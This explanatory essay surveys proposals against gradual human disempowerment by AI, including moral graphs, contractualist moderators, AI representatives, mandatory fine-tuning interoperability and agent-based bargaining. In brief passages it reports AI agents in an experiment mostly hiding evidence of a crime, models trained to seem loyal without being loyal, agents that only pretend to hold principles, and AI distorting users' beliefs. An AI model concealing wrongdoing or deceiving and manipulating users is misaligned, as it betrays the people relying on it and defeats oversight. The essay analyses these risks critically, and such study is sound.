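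Their argument also complicates full-stack alignment. They hold that institutions shape people's values, and that methods starting from individuals tend to miss this. If years of rankings have taught parents to care about test scores, a faithful record of their values will include test scores. Edelman and colleagues would answer that a thick model should detect changes in people's values that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. But people reflect using ideas they got from schools, employers and the media, so the interview alone may not show how much of a value comes from the institution. Sarkar and Faik's method could help by supplying evidence from outside the interview.

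### Corporations as test cases

Kirthana Singh Khurana's talk at the Vancouver workshop, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute lists as "Corporations as Alignment Mechanism Laboratories", proposed a different use for institutions. Lawyers had already compared the control of companies with the control of AI. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Roberto Tallarita, who wrote in 2023 that the alignment problem is "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance", which is how to make managers act for the owners.

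The idea is appealing because natural experiments already exist. Thousands of companies operate under different laws, and legislatures change those laws on known dates. A researcher could take one safeguard, such as a duty to disclose certain risks, and compare how companies behaved before and after it took effect. Others could check the data, and results could come sooner than from thick models, which researchers first have to build.

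Several legal safeguards may have counterparts for AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) mentions the fiduciary duty of loyalty, which would require an AI system to act strictly in its user's best interests while avoiding wrongdoing. It also mentions shareholders' information and control rights. For an AI system, these might become rights to inspect its records and to replace it.

Failed safeguards would be just as informative. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) examine the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic, where self-appointed guardians can override investors to protect the company's mission. According to the abstract reproduced on LexBlog, companies had tried this only once before, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. Khurana's approach would collect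 precedents of this sort, and this one concerns a mechanism on which two leading AI companies now rely. However, one failure at a very different kind of company is thin evidence.

The analogy is weakest where corporate safeguards depend on people. Directors fear prison and disgrace, auditors have reputations to protect, and an employee who finds evidence of a crime may report it. The agents in Rivasseau's experiment mostly hid the evidence. As companies replace staff with AI, they could lose safeguards that were never written into law, and judging the remaining rules by how well they worked in companies run by people would then make them seem more effective than they are.

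## Methods for recording what people value, and their tests

Thick models of value have had one sizeable trial, which predates the full-stack proposal. In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute, with funding from OpenAI, interviewed 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer difficult personal and political questions. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the result, called a moral graph. The method starts from what matters to each person. A second approach, contractualism, looks for rules that everyone affected could accept.

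### Values as attentional policies

Klingefjord and colleagues define attentional policies as criteria that a person pays attention to when making a choice. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend might check which places are open and look for one quiet enough for a long talk. Opening hours are only a means to getting dinner, but the quiet matters because she cares about the friendship. Klingefjord and colleagues call a criterion like the quiet "constitutive" because the person considers attending to it part of living well. They define a value as a set of constitutive criteria that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

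On this definition, "honesty" covers several values. One person tries to be honest by attending to the limits of the evidence, another by noticing how a listener might misunderstand, and a third by checking whether the words feel true to who they are. The lists show whether two people who both say "honesty" mean the same thing. A developer can also use them to check, for example, whether a chatbot said how weak its evidence was.

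Klingefjord and colleagues argue that such a list is harder to fake than a slogan, because people learn what to attend to only by living with a value. But people may remember the criteria that reflect well on them and forget the others. The study measured whether participants recognised themselves in their lists, which is a weaker test than using the lists to predict their next choice.

### From an interview to a ranking

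Each participant picked one of three questions a user might put to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and wanted to know what to do, one came from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one was about what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot asked for a personal story, or asked whom the participant admired and what that person would pay attention to.

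The chatbot summarised the answers on a value card with a title, a short description and the list of criteria. Participants could ask for changes. The software merged cards that listed essentially the same criteria, and 95 per cent of participants felt that the merged card represented them well.

Next, participants judged which values were wiser. One value counts as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what really mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the character had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context.

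In the homework question, participants judged igniting curiosity wiser than instilling discipline, because both aim at a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity is the better way to reach it. They drew no arrow between curiosity and a healthy family environment. Moving from one to the other would mean deciding that something else mattered more, which is a change of focus rather than a gain in wisdom.

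Finally, Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm Google's founders devised for web pages. It models a visitor moving through the graph. At each step, she has an 85% chance (the usual setting) of following an arrow to a wiser value. Otherwise, or when no arrow leads onwards, she jumps to any value at random. A value's score is the share of her time she spends on it.

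In an example with invented numbers and an invented third value, 60 of 100 parents name discipline, 30 name curiosity and 10 name showing the child what the work is for. A majority judges curiosity wiser than discipline, and a majority judges showing the purpose wiser than curiosity.

| Value | Parents who named it | Arrows pointing to it | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 60 | 0 | 18% |
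| Curiosity | 30 | 1 | 34% |
| Showing the purpose | 10 | 1 | 47% |

A vote would choose discipline. Counting arrows would leave curiosity and purpose tied, but PageRank puts purpose first because the arrow pointing to it comes from a value that people judged wiser than another. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for a referral and following the chain, instead of holding a vote. They think averaging or voting would lose what people learn as they come to understand their values better.

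If a majority also judged discipline wiser than showing the purpose, the arrows would form a loop and each value would score a third. The researchers found one small loop and ignored its arrows. They expect loops on questions about who has power over whom, and admit that their method cannot resolve them. For these questions they suggest a vote, or separate AI models for different groups. This is a serious limit for work on disempowerment, because whether a firm may replace its staff, or a government may neglect people it no longer needs, is largely a question about power.

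### What the 500 participants thought

The sample matched the American population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants ended up with a value card. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Some 89 per cent felt well represented. Participants were also shown their value between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and the same share thought its position was fair. Three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants.

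For comparison, two groups of 300 used Pol.is, a platform where people write short statements and vote on one another's. Anthropic had used it to collect principles for a chatbot. The moral graph scored higher on every reported question about legitimacy. But people may prefer talking with an attentive chatbot to reading a list of strangers' comments, which would raise the scores regardless of the quality of the resulting values.

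Participants approved of cards written for a different question about as often as cards written for their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues took this as a sign that values carry over to new situations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software had chosen cards that resembled the participant's own, and cards worded broadly enough to fit anything would give the same result.

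The other finding concerns expertise. The researchers found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and treated these participants as experts on that question. Their most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of those conversations. As judgements accumulated, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a vote count. It's a nice result, but it concerns one value in one debate. An opponent of abortion might also dispute that this experience makes someone an expert on what the girl should do.

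### Do the interviews steer people?

Klingefjord and colleagues published the interview that began with the most ideological reply to the abortion question. The participant said that God forbids killing and that the girl in the question would be committing murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal experience, the participant recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. After more questions, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their own beliefs.

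She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users, although the study's purpose was to build a shared guide from such cards. She then accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot closed the interview. In her part of the graph, the top value became "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises the user's own relationship with faith and conscience.

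The study treats this as a success because the method got past a slogan to something the person cares about. Across the sample, people whose first replies were more ideological felt just as well represented as the rest. But the card left out the participant's main claim, that abortion is wrong for everyone. The study's definition made this omission likely, because it admits only criteria that guide a person's own choices.

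On The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 325*), Edelman answered the charge that the format covertly builds in its designers' values. He proposed testing whether it can express values and norms that people already recognise, and whether it rejects things that are neither, such as the phrase "purple flamingos". The test is sensible but most persuasive when critics choose the examples, because designers are unlikely to notice a moral view that their own definition excludes.

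The stories are a bigger worry than the interviews. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each change of value would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, then asked participants whether the character had become wiser. They acknowledged that a convincing story might sway people either way, and hoped to replace the stories with real ones from users' conversations. A simple check would be to give half the participants a story in which the values change in the opposite direction. If majorities approved of both changes, the arrows would mostly reflect how persuasively GPT-4 writes. This matters more for the researchers' long-term hope that a superintelligent AI could add its own values and arrows for people to check, because people who accept whichever story they read can't provide that check.

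In 2024 the researchers were training a model on a larger graph and expected to learn soon whether users preferred it. At the end of 2025, Edelman and colleagues still considered it an open question whether values gathered this way can reliably guide an AI system in ways users would endorse. They also wanted to know whether the method works for larger and more diverse populations, since the trial covered only Americans. Edelman told Rutt that the system already works well. That fairly describes how it collects and ranks values, but the ratings give little evidence of how an AI trained on the graph would behave.

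### Contractualist models

On the podcast, Edelman distinguished values from norms by how people react to difference. People don't mind if others have different tastes, and they may welcome a value wiser than their own, but they object when someone breaks a norm, such as driving on the correct side of the road. The participant who called abortion murder was arguably stating a norm, and contractualist models suit such claims better.

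Contractualists hold that a rule is justified if the people it affects could accept it, but they disagree about why people would accept it. Some appeal to each party's self-interest, some to what people would choose from an impartial standpoint, and others to reasons nobody could reasonably reject. In 2025 the psychologist Sydney Levine and others, several of whom also co-wrote the full-stack preprint, proposed a version for AI systems called resource-rational contractualism. In this version, an AI system can't consult everyone before it acts, so it approximates the agreement they would reach and puts more effort into this when the stakes justify it.

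Edelman and colleagues give the example of an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur that they have reclaimed among themselves. The moderator would begin by identifying who is affected and which rules are possible. It would then imagine the bargain that the parties would strike, a step called virtual bargaining. One standard prediction, due to the mathematician John Nash, is that they settle on the option with the largest product of gains over having no agreement. With invented gains, the calculation looks like this:

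| Rule | Members who reclaim the word | People whom abusers target | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the word | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Allow it everywhere | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Allow it among members | 4 | 5 | 20 |

The moderator would also universalise, that is, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way. If abusers could use the word freely by claiming to be members, the targets' gain under the third rule would fall from 5 to 1 and the product to 4, so the ban would score highest. The moderator might then look for a fourth rule, such as one that lets each community's own moderators decide who belongs.

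The answer depends on the AI system's estimates of what people would gain, made without asking them. A platform that profits from lively arguments could easily end up with an AI moderator that predicts its users would agree to them. Outsiders could check for this by asking real users to negotiate the same rule and comparing the results.

The choice among the three versions also matters a great deal for disempowerment. If agreement rests on self-interest, people with nothing to offer get nothing. A company that no longer needs workers gains nothing from a deal with them, so every product in its table is zero. The version based on reasonable rejection protects displaced workers in theory, because they could reasonably reject a rule that left them destitute. In practice, someone has to make the company comply. Edelman and colleagues want agreements to be justifiable to the outside institutions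 that enforce them as well, but Kulveit and colleagues doubted that those institutions would remain accountable to people.

### Assistants and social norms

Edelman and colleagues apply thick models in five areas. One is the value-stewardship agent, an assistant that acts on its user's considered values and helps the user refine them. Edelman gave Rutt the example of a landlord. An ordinary agent would let the property to the highest bidder. A value-stewardship agent would ask the owner which past lettings had felt right and which had been hard to decide, and why. It would settle the clear cases and pass the hard ones to the owner, whose decisions it would add to its record.

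Rutt objected that would-be tenants' agents would lie to win the booking. Edelman agreed that such a market needs reputation systems and ways to verify claims, but left those to the many people already working on them. He was more interested in deals where both sides gain, such as a landlord with green sympathies offering a discount to a group that teaches permaculture. The group's long history of workshops, he said, would be hard to fake. Rutt thought an agent could fake the workshops' websites too. A truthful record of a landlord's values can also cause harm, because he may want to rent to people of his own religion or age group, and an assistant that faithfully served this preference could break the law for him.

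To avoid manipulating its user, the assistant would point out cases that the user's values handle badly, such as one where honesty would be cruel, and leave the user to revise those values. Someone still has to choose which cases to point out. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question.

The existing evidence is a demonstration in the 2024 study. One author played a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin, and GPT-4 chose a value card from the graph to guide each reply. For comparison, the researchers had Claude 2.1 pick clauses from its constitution for a similar conversation. The cards gave more specific guidance, but a single conversation with one of the inventors doesn't show how well the method would work for ordinary users.

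Research on normatively competent agents, which recognise and follow social norms, has produced more work that others can check. Tan Zhi-Xuan, a co-author of the preprint, works on inferring norms from behaviour. For example, a self-driving car might see other cars halt at a stop sign on an empty road, even though halting doesn't get their drivers home sooner. If many drivers set their goals aside in this way, the best explanation is a norm. In 2024 Ninell Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan published a version of this approach for simulated worlds with several agents, in which newcomers can learn the rules from a few demonstrations. The Normativity Lab's *Current Research* describes related work, led by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, on helping learning agents keep cooperating in unfamiliar environments.

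Both lines of research use simulated agents, so the results are easy to rerun, but it is unclear how well the methods would work with people. An agent also can't learn whether a norm is good just by watching behaviour. A robot that had learned from a segregated town would enforce segregation, and it would need something like the contractualist test to reject that norm.

### The super negotiator

For win-win negotiation, Edelman's group is working on what he calls the super negotiator. One or more AI agents would interview everyone with a stake in a dispute or contract and search for terms the parties would not have found themselves. Edelman thinks people search far too little for such terms. In a war or a divorce, the parties mostly haggle over money and property, and nobody asks neighbours or suppliers what they would concede for a settlement. Companies likewise hire a person for one vacancy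 without checking whether another job there would suit her better.

When Edelman described the project in autumn 2025, he was planning a workshop at Oxford that November with Jakob Foerster, who studies systems of many AI agents. The project then rested on a plausible argument about deals that people miss. Researchers could test it fairly easily by giving pairs of people the same dispute, with and without the negotiator, and asking both sides to rate the outcome.

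A better deal can benefit one side much more than the other. Harvard Law School's negotiation guide *value creation* advises people to claim a fair share of the value they cooperate to create. Suppose the negotiator finds a job in which a worker would produce $30,000 more a year. If she has no other offer, the company can raise her pay by only $1,000 a year and both sides are still better off. Deals like this could become more common as AI makes workers less necessary.

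Edelman and colleagues also want AI agents to commit to one another by disclosing their values, which would show how each agent would act in situations a contract doesn't cover. The researchers haven't worked out how to detect an agent that only pretends to have principles.

### Paying for good outcomes

The preprint's market intermediaries, which pay suppliers according to how much they improve customers' lives, come closest to a field trial. Edelman described one for Anthropic's Claude, in which an organisation would sign up 10,000 people who use Claude for learning or personal growth. It would offer Anthropic more than the normal price if those people made progress and less if they didn't. Anthropic's sales staff could treat the group like any corporate customer.

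The funding proposal *LLM Market Intermediaries* asked for $190,000 to prototype the idea over six months with 200 participants. In August 2025 the institute was looking for testers for a social app on which it could study the idea. If half of the participants used the intermediary, the trial could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It could still show whether an AI system's assessment of someone's life matches the person's own. But if a grant covers the payments to suppliers, the trial can't show whether customers would pay.

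*Meaning Economy Proposal* cites health insurance as the nearest precedent, since some schemes pay hospitals for keeping a population healthy. The precedent is useful partly because it has sometimes failed. Private Medicare insurers in the US receive more money for patients with more recorded illnesses, and they record more illnesses than doctors in the traditional programme do for comparable patients.

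Rutt pressed Edelman on profit with the example of breakfast cereal. Once one company adds sugar and children pester their parents for it, its rivals must follow, and the executives who started the race collect their share options. Edelman replied that such races look efficient only because markets track what people buy rather than what they want from life. He would replace the cereal market and the stock market with mechanisms based on what customers and shareholders value. This describes a different economy more than it answers Rutt's point about the present one, where the cereal company faces the same incentives as the social media app.

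In the shorter term, he hopes to find early adopters who would gain by switching. He worries that an intermediary with tens of thousands of customers could itself become powerful, so he suggested making it an auditable non-profit. His group has seven to ten such safeguards in mind, but he said he didn't know whether they would work.

### Regulation at the speed of AI

The fifth area is democratic regulation. Edelman and colleagues imagine a company whose AI system obtains permits for an infrastructure project before the many people it will displace can organise. They propose giving the residents AI representatives of their own, which would work from a moral graph of the residents' values. The Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier *Our Tech* goes further, suggesting that coordination based on a community's values could replace markets and bureaucracies in allocating labour.

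The moral graph study is the main evidence here too, and it covered three questions. Its participants judged the graph fair, but they didn't assess any decision that an official or an AI system made with it. People facing eviction might endorse every value on the list and still reject the deputy's view of which one applied. A deputy can also help only if the company has to negotiate, which depends on law and power.

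Rutt doubted that a whole society could adopt such a system in one step. He suggested starting with small communities that govern themselves differently within the existing order, as Mennonites do when they decide whether their farms may use milking machines. Edelman agreed. A community of that size could let a moral graph guide some decisions for a year, decide the rest by vote, and then ask its members which decisions they still supported.

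## AI representatives, interoperability rules and large-scale bargaining

An AI representative is an AI system that advises, negotiates or votes for one person or group and is aligned to them. Edelman and colleagues imagined such deputies for residents, and "Gradual Disempowerment" also recommended AI delegates that could argue for people's interests. Both proposals leave open who would train these systems, which matters because the companies with the best models have interests of their own. Ryan Greenblatt proposed an answer in a May 2025 post that ranked remedies by how much they would achieve for the effort. He spent about an hour and a half on the post and had doubts about the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, but his proposals are more specific than most.

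### Letting outsiders align the model

Greenblatt's first choice was mandatory interoperability for alignment and fine-tuning. A law or an industry norm would require AI companies to let other organisations fine-tune their models, that is, train the finished models further to change how they behave.

A customer who wants a chatbot to behave differently usually writes a prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. Greenblatt wanted outsiders to be able to change the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. They could run the model on any text, score each token (a word or part of a word), and use the scores to adjust all the weights. They could also attach probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal state. A firm building an AI adviser for tenants could then penalise the model at the words where it played down a landlord's breach of contract, and use a probe to look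 for signs that it was withholding information.

A company might comply in name only, by offering a service too limited to be useful or by tampering with it. Greenblatt therefore suggested that independent inspectors check the service. He thought it might be more robust for companies to instead give their weights to several secure third parties, who would run the service themselves.

Under either arrangement the public never receives the weights, which is the main difference from an open-weight release:

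| | Ordinary access to a closed model | Mandatory interoperability | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The developer | The developer or a few secure third parties | Anyone who downloads them |
| Who can retrain the model in depth | The developer | Competing outside firms | Anyone with the skill and computers |
| Who can block dangerous uses | The developer, on its own terms | Whoever enforces a shared misuse standard | Almost nobody after release |

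Greenblatt hoped the rule would spread power as open-source AI can, without the security risks. He also thought it would be easier to pass than compulsory open-sourcing, because developers could keep earning roughly as much. Many firms would sell differently trained versions of the same model and compete on how well each version served its user. A customer who suspected that one version favoured its maker could switch to another without settling for a weaker model. He compared this to Chromium, the open browser core on which Google and its rivals build their own browsers, and to rules that separate a telephone or power network from the firms that sell services over it.

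The scheme would fail if developers could ban any firm whose version they disliked. Greenblatt wanted developers to sell access as a commodity, subject only to a standard on misuse, or at least to publish their terms and process for banning users. The scheme would still need a layer that blocked help with bioweapons. Whoever ran that layer could veto what other firms trained, so the standard would have to be narrow and someone independent would have to hear appeals.

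A commenter objected that AI companies have concentrated power because they make large profits and have better models than the public, and that access to fine-tuning changes neither. Another replied that access could reduce the profits if outside firms captured some of them. The objection is fair about money, but Greenblatt's rule is mainly about loyalty, which users can't easily see. Douglas had pointed out that it is easier to train a model to make users think it did what they wanted than to train it to do it, and competition could reward models that only appear loyal. Inspectors could help by testing every version on the same cases where the user's interests conflict with the developer's, and publishing the scores.

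A co-author of *The Intelligence Curse* praised the idea and wasn't sure he had heard it before. Existing services cover parts of it. Greenblatt mentioned NDIF, a project led by the computer scientist David Bau that gives researchers deep access to models, at first mostly to study them. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, which lets customers write their own training methods, but only for models whose weights are already open. Neither places any obligation on developers of closed models.

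### A representative for everyone

Greenblatt's second proposal was to align an AI representative to each person. It would give advice and act for its owner, for instance by investing her savings as competently as a bank invests its own money. It would warn her when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government. It would also point out decisions she might regret on reflection, unless she asked it not to. He thought that if everyone had a competitive representative early enough, this would solve most of the problem, because people would effectively use the power they still had.

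His third proposal was to make society more aware of what AI can do, through transparency, public demonstrations and frequent releases, so that people negotiate while they have bargaining power. He admitted that AI might advance too fast for this to help much.

He preferred all three to spreading AI through the economy, which he expected companies to do anyway and thought would also speed up the automation of work. He was also sceptical of small, locally run models, because they would struggle to compete with big companies' models. He thought wealth redistribution and the defence of democracy were good, but that working on them now would achieve less.

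One commenter doubted that AI representatives could arrive in time. He argued that until AI is extremely capable, people who use it skilfully will get more out of it, so a corporate legal team with AI will beat a tired worker with AI. By the time skill no longer matters, he thought, AI will already have made the worker dispensable. He also expected governments to insist that every representative be loyal to the law first, which would let governments change representatives' loyalties by changing the law.

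Another commenter replied that "the powers that be" are several groups that often oppose one another, and some would find it useful to defend the scheme. Gradual disempowerment may also leave more time to respond than a sudden takeover would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand this risk much better once it starts to unfold, and could use powerful AI to respond. The timing objection is therefore strongest if wages hold up until late and then collapse, because people would have little warning before they lost their leverage.

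### Weak representatives against strong ones

Another objection in the comments on Greenblatt's post concerned computing power. If a citizen has one copy of an old model and the government runs tens of thousands of copies of a much better one, the commenter wrote, "I would expect my representative to get convinced about whatever government wants". Greenblatt had said he would not engage with the comments and did not reply directly, but his post contains part of an answer. More frequent releases would narrow the gap between the models the public can use and those that companies keep for themselves. This would make the citizen's model nearly as good as the government's, but it wouldn't reduce the number of copies the government could run.

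Kulveit developed the same objection in a post a few days later. He asked readers to imagine that people hold 60 per cent of the agency in the world, and corporations and states 20 per cent each. Giving people AI would not raise their share if corporations and states also got it, as is generally expected.

Large companies already have better lawyers than their customers, and Kulveit argued that AI could widen this advantage, betting that "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you". Companies now rely on human brains, so the best mind on their side is still a person, whom a clever opponent can sometimes outwit. They also lose information whenever employees pass it to one another. AI could remove both limits, since a company can pay for far more computation than an individual can, and its AI systems can share everything.

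The outcome may depend on whether citizens can pool their resources. If ten million adults each spent $20 a month on a representative, a company spending $100 million a year on a campaign against them would outspend each person more than 400,000 times over. Together, though, they would spend $2.4 billion a year, 24 times as much as the company. Kulveit thought pooling would be hard, because a company's AI systems can all pursue one goal while each representative serves a different person. A commenter answered that representatives could still coordinate much better than human negotiators do. Forethought, a research organisation, similarly thinks near-term AI could make it much easier for groups to find deals and hold each other to account.

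Both sides have a point, and which point matters more probably depends on the issue. Ten million people can easily agree that they don't want to lose their pensions, but they will disagree about where to build a power station, and a company could use that disagreement to divide them.

Kulveit wanted a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect bargaining, and thought anyone hopeful about AI representatives should want one too. He and his colleagues at the Alignment of Complex Systems group had begun experiments in which various kinds of AI systems negotiated with one another, but they cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. Such experiments take a lot of engineering and computing power, but they could show, for example, whether a weaker model loses a little or nearly everything in each negotiation.

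He concluded that representatives help a little, but that people also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. One reader proposed a version where the government gives every citizen an equally powerful AI, and the AIs debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population. This deals with unequal computing power, but it makes everyone depend on the government to run the system fairly.

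### Bargaining when negotiation costs almost nothing

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and its neighbours could often settle their conflict without regulation. One side would pay the other, and both would end up better off. In practice, the transaction costs of finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them usually exceed the gain. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could cut these costs enough to make such deals routine. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

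Suppose a project would bring a developer $100,000 and cost each of 1,000 residents $80, or $80,000 in all. The residents have the right to refuse. A deal could make everyone better off by sharing the $20,000 surplus.

| Cost of bargaining per resident | Total cost | Surplus left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 ($50) | 50 | −30 | No deal |
| 0.02 ($20) | 20 | 0 | Break-even |
| 0.001 ($1) | 1 | 19 | Deal |

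If bargaining costs $50 per resident, which would buy little legal advice, the developer gives up on a project that everyone could have gained from, but at $1 per resident the project goes ahead. The lower cost would also help residents organise against a project that did more harm than good.

Krier imagines agents making deals like this constantly. A delivery lorry's agent might pay a fee to use a street where a child has asthma, or take another route if that were cheaper. A neighbour in labour on her way to hospital would pay nothing. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a collective price.

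Large groups are vulnerable to holdouts, because if every resident can block the project, any one of them can demand most of the surplus. Krier proposes that residents join a bargaining club. Each privately states the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines these into a single offer. Everyone receives the same price, so a resident who exaggerates gets no larger payment and may prevent the deal.

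The rule works less well when people's losses differ. Suppose one resident really would lose 5 because of a child's illness, while the other 999 would lose 0.08 each. The total is 84.92, so the project is still worth doing. If the club shares the payment equally, this resident gets about 0.085 and is much worse off. If it pays people what they claim, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Faster negotiation doesn't remove this dilemma. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary and self-financing procedure can generally guarantee every worthwhile deal. Where exaggeration persists, Krier proposes taxing people on the values they claim. Someone who says his house is worth $10 million to block a building would pay tax on $10 million.

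### Having nothing to trade

So far the residents have had the right to refuse. Krier recognised that bargaining can't settle who starts with which rights, and that this starting allocation affects who ends up richer. The next table leaves out the small cost of bargaining and adds a second project, which does the same harm but is worth only 60 to the developer.

| Who starts with the right | Project worth 100 | Project worth 60 |
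|---|---|---|
| Residents | Built; they receive between 80 and 100 | Not built |
| Developer; residents can raise 80 | Built; they lose 80 | Not built; they pay at least 60 to stop it |
| Developer; residents can raise only 30 | Built; they lose 80 | Built; they lose 80 |

Even with equally good agents, the poorest residents can't stop a project that does more harm than good, because a market counts a loss only up to the amount people can pay to prevent it. Owning a right doesn't fully protect the poor either. Krier gave the example of a farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now.

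Disempowerment makes this worse because most people's main asset is their work. While employers need workers, a good agent can find them better jobs and higher pay. Once machines do the work for less, the same agent can bargain only with its owner's property, votes and legal rights. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked what a representative could do for a low-paid worker whom robots outclass in every task, and saw no options. The negotiation tool that Edelman's group is planning has the same limit.

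Krier suggested that governments or charities provide basic agents for the poor, as public defenders provide legal help, or give everyone an allowance of computing power. The allowance would itself be a small asset, but an agent would be of little use to people who had no income, property or enforceable rights for it to defend.

Bargaining through AI representatives would also need a state that keeps its promises. Krier cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later, because no higher authority can enforce the deal. He replied that public records of every agreement would make expropriation more politically damaging, and that automated audits could expose corruption. His reply depends on citizens still being able to punish a government politically, and the gradual disempowerment paper argued that this ability would weaken.

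Krier would settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by votes in which wealth doesn't count rather than by price. Preventing a pandemic would remain the state's job, since it can't bargain with someone who wants to release a pathogen. Each agent would serve its user within the terms of the company providing it, and both would have to stay within the law. This arrangement is sensible while the law is decent, but the commenter feared it because governments could insist on loyalty to laws that they could rewrite.

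The provider may matter as much as the state in this arrangement. Krier expects competition to weed out disloyal agents, because users can leave. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economics chapter on markets with AI agents, suggests that much depends on whether agents work inside one platform or across several. A shop has little reason to let its own assistant send customers to a cheaper rival. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Greenblatt's rule would let outsiders retrain a model, but it wouldn't require a shop to deal with the retrained model. Krier's market would therefore need a second kind of interoperability rule that gives people's agents access to the places where people trade.

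Technical standards have moved faster than law. In April 2025 Google published Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks, and later passed it to the Linux Foundation. The protocol standardises how agents communicate but does not establish whose interests they serve. ARIA, the British government's research agency, is working on trust between agents. In the thesis for its Scaling Trust programme, Obadia (2026) envisions agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate and verify on people's behalf. Hadfield and Koh (2025) make clear in *An Economy of AI Agents* that economists still consider it an open question which institutions markets of AI agents would need.

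### Democratic capabilities

Several researchers want to use AI to improve collective decisions, because voting gives people influence that doesn't depend on having something to sell. In a five-minute talk in Vancouver on "democratic capabilities", Aviv Ovadya, who heads the AI & Democracy Foundation, argued that democratic institutions must adapt to the pressures of AI development, for instance by using AI delegates and new ways to coordinate large numbers of people.

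The Living Library's *The Democratic Capabilities Gap Map* describes the foundation's attempt to make this practical. The map lists the abilities that democratic processes lack, and the research questions and missing products behind each gap, to help people decide what to fund and build. The current version focuses on deliberation by representative groups, such as citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and recommend a decision. Speed is an obvious gap, because an assembly may take months and an AI company could replace the model under discussion in that time.

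*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which Ovadya co-wrote, defines AI as democratic if democratic systems have substantively influenced or directly controlled its development, alignment and governance. Giving everyone access to a model is not enough. The paper cites as first steps Meta's Community Forums and an experiment in which Anthropic asked members of the public for principles for a chatbot. In both cases the company decided what to do with the answers. The AI & Democracy Foundation says its team has since supported pilots at several leading AI developers and designed or led more than 30 intensive deliberations for governments and public utilities. A pilot shifts power only if the organisation commits in advance to following the result, or at least to explaining publicly any decision not to.

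California has gone further than a pilot with Engaged California, which Harvard's Ash Center describes as the first state-run deliberation programme in the United States. A new law aims to make the programme last. Participants speak for themselves, so it provides no evidence about AI delegates yet, but it would be a good place to test them. Officials could put the same question to a group of residents and to AI systems trained on those residents' views, then count how often each AI delegate reached the same conclusion as the resident it represented did after hearing the evidence.

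## Measurements and experiments on human influence

An AI representative helps its owner only if she can tell when its advice misleads her. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between the public and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to see how often people might fail to notice misleading advice. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had co-written the gradual disempowerment preprint. ICML listed the paper as a poster in 2026.

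### Disempowerment in a single conversation

Sharma and colleagues looked for situational disempowerment, in which an AI interaction leaves a person with distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An AI system might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the area is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might distort her value judgements by pressuring her into putting economic needs above wildlife when she doesn't really believe that. Her actions might be distorted if she understands the facts and knows her own opinion, but asks the system to draft a public comment to save time and submits something that doesn't reflect her position.

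Losing a skill does not by itself count as losing influence. For example, a driver who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars has not lost influence in the relevant sense.

Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They compared this to the position of a doctor, who could mislead a patient, whether or not he does, because he controls her prescriptions and much of what she knows about her own health.

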